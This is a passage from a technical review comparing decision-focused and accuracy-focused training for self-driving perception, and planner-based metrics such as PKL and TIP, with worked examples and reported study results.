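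In their simplest example, there are two actions, −1 and +1, and the cost is the action multiplied by a random number $Y$. The mean of $Y$ is an observed feature $z$, so the best action changes at $z = 0$. The values of $z$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model predicts $z - \theta$ and has to learn that $\theta$ is 0.

Accuracy training averages $z - Y$ over all the examples, so each one helps locate $\theta$. With noise of variance 1, the expected regret is $1/(2n)$. Decision training picks the $\theta$ with the lowest total decision loss on the same examples. Moving $\theta$ between two neighbouring values of $z$ doesn't change any decision, so every position in that gap gives the same total loss. In 500 repetitions at each sample size from 32 to 2,048, Hu and colleagues found that regret fell as $n^{-1.02}$ with accuracy training and $n^{-0.669}$ with decision training, close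 to the predicted rates.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a related result for nonlinear costs. Here, accuracy training fits a whole probability distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The theorem assumes that the problem is smooth, that the best decision and the best parameters are unique, and that the model family includes the true distribution. Under these assumptions, in large samples, accuracy training is no more likely than decision training to produce regret above any given level, with the probability taken over random draws of the training data. This property, called stochastic dominance, is stronger than a lower average regret.

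Regret shrinks as $1/n$ under both approaches in this setting, so maximum likelihood's advantage is a constant factor. It has this advantage because its variance is the lowest possible in large samples, as the Cramér–Rao bound implies.

The newsvendor problem, a standard test case in this literature, gives an idea of the size of the factor. A shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit has a cost of 5 and each unit short a cost of 1, so the best order is the level that demand falls below one time in six. If demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that level is 0.97 below the mean. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by the average of past demand, with a variance of $1/n$. With a single product, decision training amounts to ordering the one-sixth quantile of past demand, whose variance is

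$$\frac{\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac56}{n\,\varphi(0.97)^2} \approx \frac{2.2}{n},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The decision-trained shop therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same regret.

When the model is misspecified, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that regret then settles at a level that more data cannot lower, and that this level is never higher for decision training than for accuracy training. With enough data, decision training finds the parameters with the lowest regret, so accuracy training of the same model cannot do better.

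### When the model is slightly wrong

No real model is exactly right, so based on the 2023 theorems alone, decision training would always be the better choice given enough data. The amount of data needed depends on how wrong the model is.

Suppose that the shop's demand really has a standard deviation of $s$, while the model still assumes 1. The accuracy-trained shop orders 0.97 below the mean when it should order $0.97s$ below. In large samples, and up to a common factor, the expected regrets are

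$$\text{accuracy training: } 0.94\,(s-1)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{decision training: } \frac{2.2\,s^2}{n}.$$

Accuracy training has a fixed bias and less noise. The two are equal at about $n = 1.31\,s^2/(s-1)^2$.

| True standard deviation | Examples needed before decision training wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1.01 | about 13,400 |
| 1.1 | about 160 |
| 1.3 | about 25 |

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, analyze this trade-off in general by comparing the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Accuracy training has the lowest regret when the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, and decision training has lower regret than accuracy training when it is much larger. When the two are of similar size, decision training has less bias and more variance, and either method can have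 the lower regret.

Lan and colleagues also include a model-free method, sample average approximation, which picks the decision that would have performed best on the past data. It has the least bias and the most variance of the three methods, and decision training falls between it and accuracy training on both. In their experiments on a newsvendor problem with several products, accuracy training did best under mild misspecification and the model-free method did best under severe misspecification. Decision training had the lowest regret in the intermediate case, although the theory does not guarantee this. The model-free method is harder to apply to perception, where decisions must depend on sensor data.

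Some kinds of misspecification do almost no harm. Lan and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution tilted slightly to one side. The result is no longer normal, but a small tilt looks almost the same as a small shift of the mean, so a model with an adjustable mean can fit it closely. Knowing that a model is misspecified is therefore not enough to predict that decision training will help.

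Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, look more closely at how regret varies from one training set to another. In simplified notation, their expansions are

$$R_{\text{decision}} \approx \kappa_D + \frac{G_D}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{accuracy}} \approx \kappa_A + \frac{N}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{G_A}{n}.$$

The constants $\kappa$ are the regrets that remain with unlimited data, and $\kappa_A$ is at least as large as $\kappa_D$. $N$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero, so it spreads out the regret of accuracy training without raising its average. Decision training has no such term, because near its own optimum a small error in the parameters hardly changes the cost. Elmachtoub and colleagues call the smaller constant and the missing noise term a "universal double benefit".

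The benefit of decision training shrinks as the model approaches the truth. The two constants then converge, $N$ vanishes, and the last terms determine which method has lower regret. Accuracy training has the smaller last term when the model is well specified and, under further conditions, when it is slightly misspecified. In some cases, decision training usually gives lower regret but is more likely to give very large regret. A developer who trains a safety-critical model on a single dataset may care more about the rare bad outcome than the typical one.

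### Evidence from benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared decision training with accuracy training on a shortest-path problem with 40 road segments, whose costs depend on five features through a degree-five polynomial. They used SPO+ for decision training, because minimising regret directly was not feasible, and squared error for accuracy training. They used training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples and repeated each test 50 times.

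| Model | Can it represent the true costs? | Lower regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear in the correct 31 polynomial terms | Yes | Squared error |
| Linear in the five raw features | No | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | Only approximately | Squared error |

With the five raw features, SPO+ reduced the regret caused by a poor model, but regret could still be high in absolute terms. The kernel model trained on squared error came close to the correctly specified one, so a better model removed most of the problem that decision training had only reduced. However, above 500 examples, the SPO+ version of the kernel model needed so much computation that Hu and colleagues switched to a different optimisation method, which may account for some of its higher regret.

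The results in the previous section fit this pattern. Shah and colleagues obtained their largest gain on a problem designed to be misspecified, in which a straight line had to approximate a cubic. Berden and colleagues used linear predictors, and SPO+ removed most of the regret that squared error left on random linear programs, but only about a fifth of it on the knapsack problem. The costs of the linear programs had no noise, so a linear model that could represent them would have learned them almost exactly from squared error. The regret there therefore probably comes from misspecification. The problems differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best.

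The benchmark by Mandi and colleagues is broader, testing eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems, but it also covers only uncertain costs. It does not cover cases where missing an object changes which paths appear open.

### Data, training and changing conditions

A well-specified model learns more slowly with decision training because, as Liu explains, the steps from prediction to decision to cost filter out much of the information in the observations. The same filtering helps a misspecified model fit what matters for the decision.

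Training on decisions also changes which data are worth collecting. In Liu's routing example, conditions range from 0 to 8, but the useful observations are between 0 and 2, because the better route is already obvious beyond 4. Training on accuracy also benefits from data near the decision threshold. If the pedestrian dataset contained only scenes with $z$ between 0 and 0.2, the squared-error line would be $0.2z - 0.0067$ and the car would brake from $z = 0.058$. The average regret over the full range of scenes would fall from 1.06 to 0.01. In this example, an engineer who knows roughly where the threshold is can therefore get nearly all the benefit without a decision loss.

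Hu and colleagues point out that the decision loss is hard to minimise because it is nonconvex, so a training run can get stuck at a poor solution. SPO+ is convex, but they note that its guarantee holds only when the model is well specified, and in that case they would expect accuracy training to do better anyway. SPO+ can still succeed without the guarantee, as it did with the five raw features.

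The decision loss may also leave the predictions largely undetermined. In the pedestrian example, every rising line that crosses 0.005 at $z = 0.071$ has zero regret, so different training runs could produce very different models. For a pedestrian standing in the path, where a collision would be certain, a line with a slope of 1 gives a risk of 0.93 and a line with a slope of 0.1 gives 0.098. This matters to anyone who reads the output as a probability or wants to use it with a planner that has different penalties.

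Conditions can also change after training. Liu's example shows why standard measures of change are unreliable for detecting whether the best decision has changed. Adding 5 to the cost of the uncertain route wherever $x$ is below 1 alters the data drastically but leaves the best decision the same everywhere. A slight change in costs near $x = 1$, however, could move the switching point while barely affecting those measures. An engineer monitoring a decision-trained model would therefore have to track cases near the switching point separately.

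Disturbed inputs cause a similar problem. Suppose the sensor reads $z$ too high by 0.05 in half the scenes and too low by 0.05 in the other half. The decision-trained line was exactly right for clean inputs and has no margin for these errors, so its average regret rises from 0 to 0.18. Braking too late accounts for more of the regret than braking too early, so the best switching point on the disturbed readings is lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.071. Decision training would find this point if the training data contained the same disturbances, which would reduce the regret to 0.15. With clean training data, nothing in the loss would create a safety margin.

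### Where to expect a gain

A practical first check is to plot an accuracy-trained model's regret against training set size. If regret keeps falling as the training set grows, lack of data is probably the main problem, and decision training could make that problem worse. If regret levels off well above what the sensors should allow, the model is probably misspecified in a way that affects decisions. Even then, Hu and colleagues' kernel results suggest trying a more flexible model before decision training. Engineers can still train that model for accuracy with standard tools and inspect its output separately from the decision.

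Decision training is most promising when a more flexible model can't be used, for example because the network must be small enough to run in a car in real time, or because people need a model they can understand, such as a shallow decision tree. The gain then depends on whether the errors fall near the planner's thresholds, whether there are enough examples from that region to outweigh the extra noise, and whether the training loss keeps the real ratio between the penalties. SPO+ with outcome labels doesn't keep that ratio in the braking example, where it treats a phantom and a collision as equally serious.

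It is uncertain how far this carries over to large perception networks. They are flexible, like the kernel model, but the theorems on nonlinear costs assume a single best setting of the parameters, and a network with millions of weights usually has many that work equally well. Road data are also plentiful for ordinary traffic but scarce for the near-collisions where a braking threshold matters. A network can therefore be accurate on average and still make large errors in near-collisions, where decision training also has few examples to learn from.

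## Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

A developer can also train a detector for accuracy in the usual way and use the planner only to score the result, with a planner-centric metric. Philion and colleagues used one such metric, Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), to find Megvii's worst phantom. PKL compares the planner's predicted path for the car given the annotated objects with its predicted path given the detected ones. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, by Wei-Xin Li and Xiaodong Yang of the self-driving company QCraft, introduces a metric called TIP that instead compares the expected utilities of the planner's options.

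### Planning KL-Divergence

PKL needs a planner that outputs probabilities instead of a single path. For this, Philion and colleagues built a neural network that works on a grid of 30-centimetre cells, reaching from 17 metres behind the car to 60 metres ahead. The network receives three map layers (pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks) and the boxes of all objects at five moments over the past two seconds. It outputs the probability that the car will be in each cell at each quarter-second over the next four seconds.

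Let $p_\Delta(x)$ be the probability of cell $x$ after $\Delta$ seconds when the planner receives the annotated objects, and $q_\Delta(x)$ the probability when it receives the detected ones. Then

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_\Delta \sum_x p_\Delta(x)\,\log\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse. The score for a dataset is the average over its moments.

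Suppose only two cells matter at some time step, one the car reaches if it keeps going and one it occupies if it stops. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A phantom car ahead swaps these probabilities, and the divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. A phantom behind the car might change them only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a divergence of 0.002.

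The planner learns which objects matter only from the nuScenes recordings. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million paths, mostly those of other cars in the scene. Adding these to the recording car's own paths reduced the average error in the planner's most likely position from 1.47 to 1.27 metres on new drives by the recording car. The researchers describe the planner as "good enough" for comparing detectors, but do not claim that it could drive.

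### The independence assumptions

The formula simplifies a larger quantity. Philion and colleagues start from the joint probability of where every road user will be over the next few seconds, and ask how it changes if the self-driving car has faulty perception while everyone else sees perfectly. To make this computable, they assume that nobody receives new information during those seconds. Road users then can't react to one another, so they move independently and the joint probability is a product with one factor for each of them. The other road users' factors are the same with true and faulty perception, so they cancel, leaving only the self-driving car's factor.

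This assumption excludes some of the harm a phantom can do. If the car stops for a phantom, the driver behind has to brake, but PKL does not account for that driver's reaction. Philion and colleagues defend the assumption for short periods because they want to measure how well perception at one moment supports anticipation.

They also treat the car's position at each time step as independent of its position at the others, which turns the divergence into a sum over time steps. The derivation doesn't require this assumption, which comes from their planner and discards information. A planner that passes an obstacle either entirely on the left or entirely on the right can have the same probabilities at each step as one that weaves between the two sides, so PKL can't distinguish them.

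### Noise, distance and speed

To test PKL, Philion and colleagues treated the nuScenes annotations as the output of a perfect detector and then added errors. They shifted, rotated and resized the boxes by random amounts, and randomly dropped some and added others. PKL and NDS both got worse as each type of error increased, but PKL was more sensitive to heading errors. Waymo's benchmark includes a score that gives heading extra weight by design, whereas PKL's extra weight came from training, presumably because a car's heading is a good predictor of where it will go.

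These tests show only that PKL responds to errors that NDS already covers. In a second experiment, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, which kept the number of misses roughly constant, and varied how far those vehicles were from the car. NDS hardly changed. PKL's formula has no term for distance or speed, but PKL got worse the closer the missing vehicles were and, when the test was repeated with speed in place of distance, the faster they were moving.

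The same approach can map what matters to the plan in a single scene. Removing the objects one at a time showed that the most important one was not always the nearest. Placing a one-metre-square phantom object at each point of a grid showed that the positions with the worst effect on the plan were mostly along the car's most likely path.

The Megvii detector scored best under PKL while the car was waiting at a traffic light, even though it detected several people who weren't there. These false detections made no difference because the car was stationary. Philion and colleagues point out that an autonomous taxi would need to detect people on the pavement accurately, and they propose using PKL alongside task-agnostic metrics.

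### Asking people which errors are dangerous

Philion and colleagues also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pairs of animations of the same two-second scene with different detection errors, and asked which was more dangerous. The survey called the car "Herbie" so that people would sympathise with it. Every animation had small random errors in position, size and heading, a 5% chance of missing each object, and exactly one phantom object per frame.

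The study collected 730 responses on 75 scenes where PKL and NDS differed on which animation was worse. PKL's ranking matched 79% of the responses.

Because the study left out the cases in which the metrics agree, the 79% is not a general rate of agreement with human judgment. NDS was also designed to score a whole dataset, so Philion and colleagues had to construct a local version that counted only the object classes present in each short segment. One worker correctly explained that "something isn't in Herbie's path but it thinks something is", but others misunderstood the task and thought they had watched a collision. The result is reasonable evidence that PKL matches people's sense of which errors look dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that it identifies the errors that cause accidents.

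### PKL on the nuScenes leaderboard

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, computed PKL for every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all submissions, but only 0.47 among the competitive detectors, those with an mAP above 45%. The two metrics therefore identify the same detectors as bad, but would rank the good ones differently. Part of the drop is expected, since correlations usually weaken when all the candidates are similar in quality.

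The scores also respond differently to driving conditions. The table gives the median PKL, followed by mAP, for three of the detectors.

| | Noah (LiDAR) | Megvii (LiDAR) | MonoDIS (camera) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scenes | 0.65, 65% | 0.77, 53% | 1.79, 30% |
| Rain | 0.98, 56% | 1.12, 42% | 2.52, 28% |
| Night | 0.25, 39% | 0.30, 37% | 1.22, 8% |
| Car stationary | 0.14, 62% | 0.13, 49% | 0.53, 37% |

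At night, all three detectors found far fewer objects, yet their PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, particularly pedestrians. PKL got worse at intersections and in dense traffic, where mAP stayed about the same or improved. PKL reflects how hard the scene is to plan in as well as how good the detector is, so comparing two detectors by PKL makes sense only on the same scenes.

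The night result is also a reason to be careful with medians. Guo and colleagues report them to limit the influence of outliers, but outliers are often what matters most for safety. A detector that puts a phantom object directly ahead in one frame out of a hundred has almost the same median as one that never does, though their means would differ noticeably.

PKL ignores a detection's confidence, so the evaluator has to choose a confidence cut-off first. Guo and colleagues used the cut-off that best balances precision and recall for each class, and found that this came close to minimising PKL as well. The choice can still change which of two similar detectors scores better. With a cut-off of 0.3 for cars, Noah had a better PKL than Megvii (0.71 against 0.77), but at 0.2 Megvii did better (0.85 against 0.93).

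In an extreme test, Guo and colleagues surrounded the car with a ring of phantom cars 3 metres away. A ring of 5 gave a PKL of 199, but a ring of 30 gave only 179, so adding errors can improve the score. They think the planner may search for a path through light traffic and stay put when there is none. They recommend giving the planner the objects' past trajectories and the navigation route. Without a route, it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection.

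### A change of plan is not its cost

PKL measures how much the predicted path changes. Li and Yang object that this is a poor guide to how much harm the change does, and illustrate the point with four cases involving traffic cones:

- A phantom cone sends the car on a long detour around nothing. The path changes a lot, but the cost is only a detour.
- An error leads to a slight swerve to the right, and the car hits a cone. The path hardly changes, but the cost is much higher.
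- The car can pass on either side equally well, and an error makes it choose the other side. The path changes considerably at no cost.
- Phantom cones appear on both sides, and the car drives between them exactly as it would have driven anyway. The path is unchanged, but the planner now assigns it a cost for passing close to two obstacles.

The logarithm in PKL can also make the score large when a detection error changes only the probabilities of unlikely actions. For example, a planner might give a car waiting at a light a probability of 0.95 of staying put and 0.05 of creeping forward. If a detection error reduces the second figure to one in a million, the divergence is 0.49, although the car stays put either way. An error that changes the probabilities of driving on and stopping from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 changes the most likely action, but the divergence is only 0.08. When Li and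 Yang computed both scores with Philion's planner, PKL was large for some scenes in which the car would remain stationary regardless, because of differences in the probabilities of very unlikely positions.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL distances for another reason: they assume some real randomness in the controller or the data. For a deterministic planner, the divergence is zero if the path stays the same and infinite if it changes at all.

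### Expected utility as an inner product

TIP is designed for planners with an explicit utility function, like the one in the braking example. If perception gives each possible state of the world $s$ a probability $q(s)$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(q, a) = \sum_s q(s)\,U(s, a) = \langle q, U_a\rangle.$$

The expression on the right is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one from perception and one from the planner. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For continuous quantities such as positions, the sum becomes an integral. Li and Yang prove that the same geometry applies if the probability density is square-integrable, as it is for most common distributions. They treat a detector that reports one definite position as the limit of ever narrower distributions.

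Let $p$ be the true distribution and $a^*$ the best action under it. The planner's preference for $a^*$ over another action $a$, given the perception output $q$, is the difference between their expected utilities:

$$\xi(q) = \langle q, \Delta U\rangle, \qquad \Delta U = U_{a^*} - U_a.$$

As long as this is positive for every alternative, the planner still chooses $a^*$. A perception error $q - p$ changes the preference by $\langle q - p, \Delta U\rangle$. As with any vector, it is possible to split the error into a part that lies along $\Delta U$ and a part at right angles to it:

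$$q - p = \underbrace{\frac{\langle q-p,\,\Delta U\rangle}{\lVert\Delta U\rVert^2}\,\Delta U}_{\text{planning-critical}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{planning-invariant}}.$$

The remainder is orthogonal to $\Delta U$, so it can't affect the choice between these two actions, however large it is. The planning-critical part therefore accounts for the entire change in preference.

A real planner compares many actions, and each alternative has its own $\Delta U$ and its own split. The TIP score is the worst case:

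$$\text{TIP} = \min_{a}\,\langle q-p,\ U_{a^*}-U_a\rangle.$$

The minimum covers every action the planner considered with either the true or the detected objects. Comparing $a^*$ with itself gives a change of zero, so the score is never positive, and lower scores are worse.

Li and Yang estimate the expected utilities from random samples of world states. Their bound implies that, if all utilities lie between −10 and 10, the estimate from 1,000 samples has at most about a 1.4% chance of being off by more than 1. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of objects in the scene, but multiplying the penalties by ten can require up to a hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

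### A cone on a six-metre road

Li and Yang illustrate the split with a car 2 metres wide, driving along the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands on a line across the road at position $x$, which runs from −3 at the left edge to 3 at the right. If the cone is between −1 and 1, driving on hits it and has a utility of −10. Otherwise driving on has a utility of 0. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

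The cone is actually near the left edge, equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and −2. Perception places it between −1 and 0, in the car's path. The table gives the values for each stretch of the line, with probabilities per metre.

| | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True density $p$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported density $q$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
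| $\Delta U$, driving on minus braking | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Error $q - p$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning-critical part | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Planning-invariant part | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

Given the truth, the preference for driving on is $1 \times 5 = +5$. Given the report, it is $1 \times (-5) = -5$, so the car brakes for a cone it would have passed. The TIP score is the change, −10.

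For the split, $\lVert\Delta U\rVert^2$ is 150, with 25 from each of the 6 metres. The planning-critical part is therefore $-10/150 = -1/15$ times $\Delta U$, which gives the thirds in the table. The energy of an error is the sum of its squares over the line. The whole error has an energy of 2 and the planning-critical part has an energy of $6 \times 1/9 = 2/3$, so one third of the error's energy is planning-critical and the other two thirds make no difference to the choice.

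This share is a poor measure of how serious the error is. On a road 12 metres wide, the same error would cause the same needless stop, but only one sixth of its energy would be planning-critical. Making both penalties ten times larger would leave the share at one third but change the score from −10 to −100, because the score depends only on the change in preference.

The example also shows how much this differs from matching by distance. If perception moved the cone 5 metres, from between −3 and −2 to between 2 and 3, the result would count as a miss and a phantom at every mAP matching distance, but the preference would stay at +5. If perception moved the cone only 1 metre, from between −2 and −1 to between −1 and 0, the detection would count as a match at matching distances of 2 and 4 metres, but the decision would be reversed.

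Some perception errors increase the preference for the better action. In another example by Li and Yang, the cone is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. Driving on has a two-thirds chance of hitting it, so its expected cost is 6.7 and braking is better by 1.7. Perception wrongly narrows the position to between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes a collision look certain and increases the preference for braking to 5. With only these two actions, TIP is zero. PKL is positive whenever the predicted positions change, regardless of direction.

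### Preference is not regret

TIP evaluates actions in the perceived scene, while regret evaluates the chosen action in the real scene. TIP therefore doesn't quite reflect the actual severity of an error, although Li and Yang present it that way. The braking example, where braking has a loss of 5 and hitting an obstacle a loss of 100, shows the difference.

| Real scene | Reported probability of an obstacle | Preference for the right action, true → reported | TIP | Action | Regret |
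| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 1 | 5 → −95 | −100 | Brake | 5 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 95 → −5 | −100 | Drive on | 95 |
| Obstacle | 0.04 | 95 → −1 | −96 | Drive on | 95 |
| Obstacle | 0.06 | 95 → 1 | −94 | Brake | 0 |

The phantom and the missed obstacle get the same score, although one causes a needless stop and the other a collision. With two actions, this happens whatever the losses are, because swapping the real and the reported scene also swaps the right and the wrong action, and the two changes of sign cancel. Raising the loss for a collision to 1,000 would widen the gap between the regrets, but both errors would still get the same score, −1,000. With more than two actions, the scores may not be exactly equal, but they still don't account for the outcome of the chosen action in the real scene.

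The last two rows show TIP's compensating advantage. The reports of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same error, and TIP scores them similarly, although their regrets differ by 95. An engineer looking for weaknesses may well want to know that the car nearly drove on after the report of 0.06. Similarly, the car passes between the two phantom cones without harm, so the regret is zero, but TIP reflects the change in the planner's comparison, and in a slightly narrower lane the car might have stopped. TIP is best understood as a measure of how strongly an error changes the planner's comparison, whether or not the error leads to a loss.

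### Results with TIP

Li and Yang tested TIP with QCraft's own planner, whose utility function rewards smooth motion, distance from obstacles, compliance with traffic rules and progress towards the destination. In road tests of the planner covering 10,000 miles a week, a human had to intervene about once every 111 miles.

One of their recorded scenes shows how TIP and PKL can differ. The car was braking gently behind another vehicle when the detector falsely reported an object just ahead. The planner then called for hard braking, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) went from −0.7 to −76 m/s³, where the typical limit is about −1. But the car was moving so slowly that its planned positions hardly changed. The scene had a PKL of 0.8 and a TIP of −115. The two scales are not comparable, but one of QCraft's detectors had an overall PKL of 8.1 and an overall TIP of −10.5. Relative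 to those scores, the error in this scene was a tenth of the usual size by PKL and eleven times the usual size by TIP.

Li and Yang also followed that detector through 15 epochs, or passes over the training data. NDS tended to rise until the end, so a developer relying on it would usually keep the final version. PKL and TIP did not improve significantly after the seventh epoch, and some versions from the middle of training had better scores than the last. This is probably because the training loss is dominated by the many distant objects, which are hard to detect and rarely affect the plan. Li and Yang suggest that stopping early might benefit driving. But both scores come from recordings, so the experiment can't show that a car would drive better with the earlier versions.

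They then compared the detector with two others based on PillarNeXt, one using a single LiDAR frame and one using five. SDE-APD is a precision score that gives much more weight to objects near the car. The table shows PKL in its original form, where lower is better.

| Detector | NDS | SDE-APD | PKL | TIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QCraft's own | 0.730 | 0.843 | 8.1 | −10.5 |
| PillarNeXt, one frame | 0.693 | 0.852 | 9.2 | −11.7 |
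| PillarNeXt, five frames | 0.744 | 0.878 | 7.9 | −9.1 |

The single-frame version can't measure velocity well, and every score puts it last except SDE-APD, which doesn't cover velocity. NDS, PKL and TIP rank the three detectors in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose among them could have used NDS, which doesn't need a planner. The planner-centric scores seem more useful for finding individual scenes where a detector causes trouble.

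For such scenes, Li and Yang ran their own human study. They collected 258 pairs of scenarios with errors from real perception output, and 10 drivers judged which scenario in each pair had the worse error. When TIP and another metric gave different answers, the drivers agreed with TIP in 82% of cases for NDS, 66% for SDE-APD and 61% for PKL.

The errors are more realistic than the random ones in the Mechanical Turk study, and the judges were drivers. But each pair combined two different scenarios, so a judgment about the error could also reflect how hazardous the traffic looked. Only ten drivers took part, and the company that developed the metric ran the study. The 61% in the comparison with PKL would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points even if all 258 pairs had been included, and more if the drivers' individual habits matter. The preference for both planner-centric scores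 over NDS is large and appears in both studies, while only this study supports TIP's modest advantage over PKL.

### Every score depends on a planner

Li and Yang acknowledge that the results of any planner-centric metric hold only for the planner that produced them. They advise verifying the planner first and comparing only scores from the same planner. By their count, QCraft's planner had covered 100,000 miles of city driving, while PKL's planner was validated on about 4,000 recorded paths totaling less than 200 miles.

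The choice of planner can determine whether errors behind the car affect the score. QCraft's planner never reverses, and a missed vehicle behind the car had no effect on TIP. When Li and Yang computed TIP with Philion's planner, some errors behind the car received substantial scores because that planner occasionally predicts that the car will reverse. Changing a planner's priority from comfort to safety can also change which missed obstacle is scored as worst.

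Researchers have nevertheless used PKL as a general measure of planning quality. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), for example, uses it to evaluate the trajectories that result from a detector's output. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) test how far this use is justified. They ran a camera detector on nuScenes at low and high resolution, computed how much the higher resolution improved PKL and TIP for each frame, and used each metric to pick the 20% of frames with the largest improvement. The table shows the reduction in decision loss from each selection as a fraction of the reduction from a perfect choice of frames, for three ways of measuring the loss. Both metrics used Philion's planner.

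| How the decision loss was measured | PKL | TIP | Random frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same planner, against its own output with the true objects | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Same planner, against the path the car actually took | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| A separate braking controller | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The values in the top row are high partly because PKL and this loss are computed from the same network outputs. They fall by more than half when the comparison is with the path the human driver took. For the braking controller, the values are small, and the uncertainty interval for TIP includes negative values. A risk-weighted count of errors, which needs no planner, reached 0.58 for this controller.

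In these tests, Cong and Luong gave every correctly matched object its true position. When they instead used positions estimated from the camera image, as a real car must, the risk-weighted count fell to 0.23 on the braking controller, while PKL and TIP reached 0.29 and 0.27. Unlike a count of found and missed objects, these planner-centric metrics can account for a badly estimated distance. Still, all three values are much closer to random selection, at 0.14, than to a perfect choice, so a score based on another planner probably offers little guidance for improving a particular braking system. It is a separate question whether the scores predict how a car drives when its actions affect what happens next.

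The scores are also hard to interpret. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that metrics like PKL give no physical quantity for an individual error, such as how much braking it would require. A PKL of 0.77 or a TIP of −10.5 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, so neither can serve as a safety limit unless someone works out what the values correspond to on the road.

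A bad score may also result mainly from a weakness in the planner. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for perception errors that make a planner fail. The errors it found were likely under a statistical model of perception errors, and the perception output still scored well on NDS. Some of them revealed weaknesses in the planner's algorithm. If a planner brakes hard because a box has shifted by a few centimetres, PKL and TIP give the detector a worse score, although the planner may be the part that needs repair.

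A flawed planner can also hide detection errors. A planner that ignored other road users would give the same output with true and detected objects, so every detector would have a perfect PKL of 0. Removing all detections is a simple test for this flaw, and Philion's planner passes it, with a mean PKL of 54.6 according to Guo and colleagues. No such simple test exists for subtler flaws, such as giving too little weight to cyclists. A detector that misses cyclists would score well with such a planner, and only someone who examined the planner separately would find out why.

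## Weighting errors without running a planner

Scoring perception errors without running a planner keeps a planner's flaws from affecting the score, but researchers then need another way to decide which errors matter. Some researchers learn this from recorded driving. Others calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer, or write rules about distance and injury.

### Keeping the cost function and dropping the planner

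Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that when PKL gets worse, an engineer can't tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. They add that real vehicles mostly plan by optimization or search, not with a neural network like PKL's. Their earlier paper, *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), lists four requirements for a better metric:

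1. It should capture asymmetry, so that a catastrophic error scores worse than a harmless error of the same size.
2. It should reflect the task without depending on any one method of performing the task.
3. It should be practical to compute on large datasets.
4. People should be able to interpret it.

The second requirement rules out methods that run a specific planner, as PKL and TIP do. Such a planner may need its input in a particular format, which favours detectors that produce that format.

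Ivanovic and Pavone use a cost function instead. Different planners can minimize the same cost function and still produce different paths, so the function describes what good driving is without fixing how to compute it. Theirs is a weighted sum of features:

$$c = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures a quantity such as the distance from the lane centre or the closeness of other road users. The weights $\theta_i$ come from inverse optimal control, which takes recorded paths and finds the cost function weights that make them look close to optimal. The version used here assumes only that small changes to a driver's path would not have improved it.

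The next step is to differentiate the cost with respect to the reported or predicted position of each road user $a$. If the size of this gradient, $g_a$, is large, a small shift in that road user's position changes the cost a lot. The gradient then weights an ordinary error measure:

$$\text{planning-informed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} f(a, g)\cdot \text{error}_a.$$

One possible weight is $f = 1 + g_a/\sum_{a'} g_{a'}$, which lies between 1 and 2. An error about a road user with no influence on the car therefore counts at least half as much as one about the most influential road user. In the braking example, however, the regret of a missed obstacle was 19 times that of a phantom (95 versus 5).

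### Two wrong predictions of an oncoming vehicle

In a simple simulation, a car has to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Two predictions of that vehicle's path have the same average displacement error (0.075) and the same final error (0.15). The gradient is 0.90 for the prediction that veers into the car's path, 0.21 for the one that steers away, and 0.57 for the vehicle's true path.

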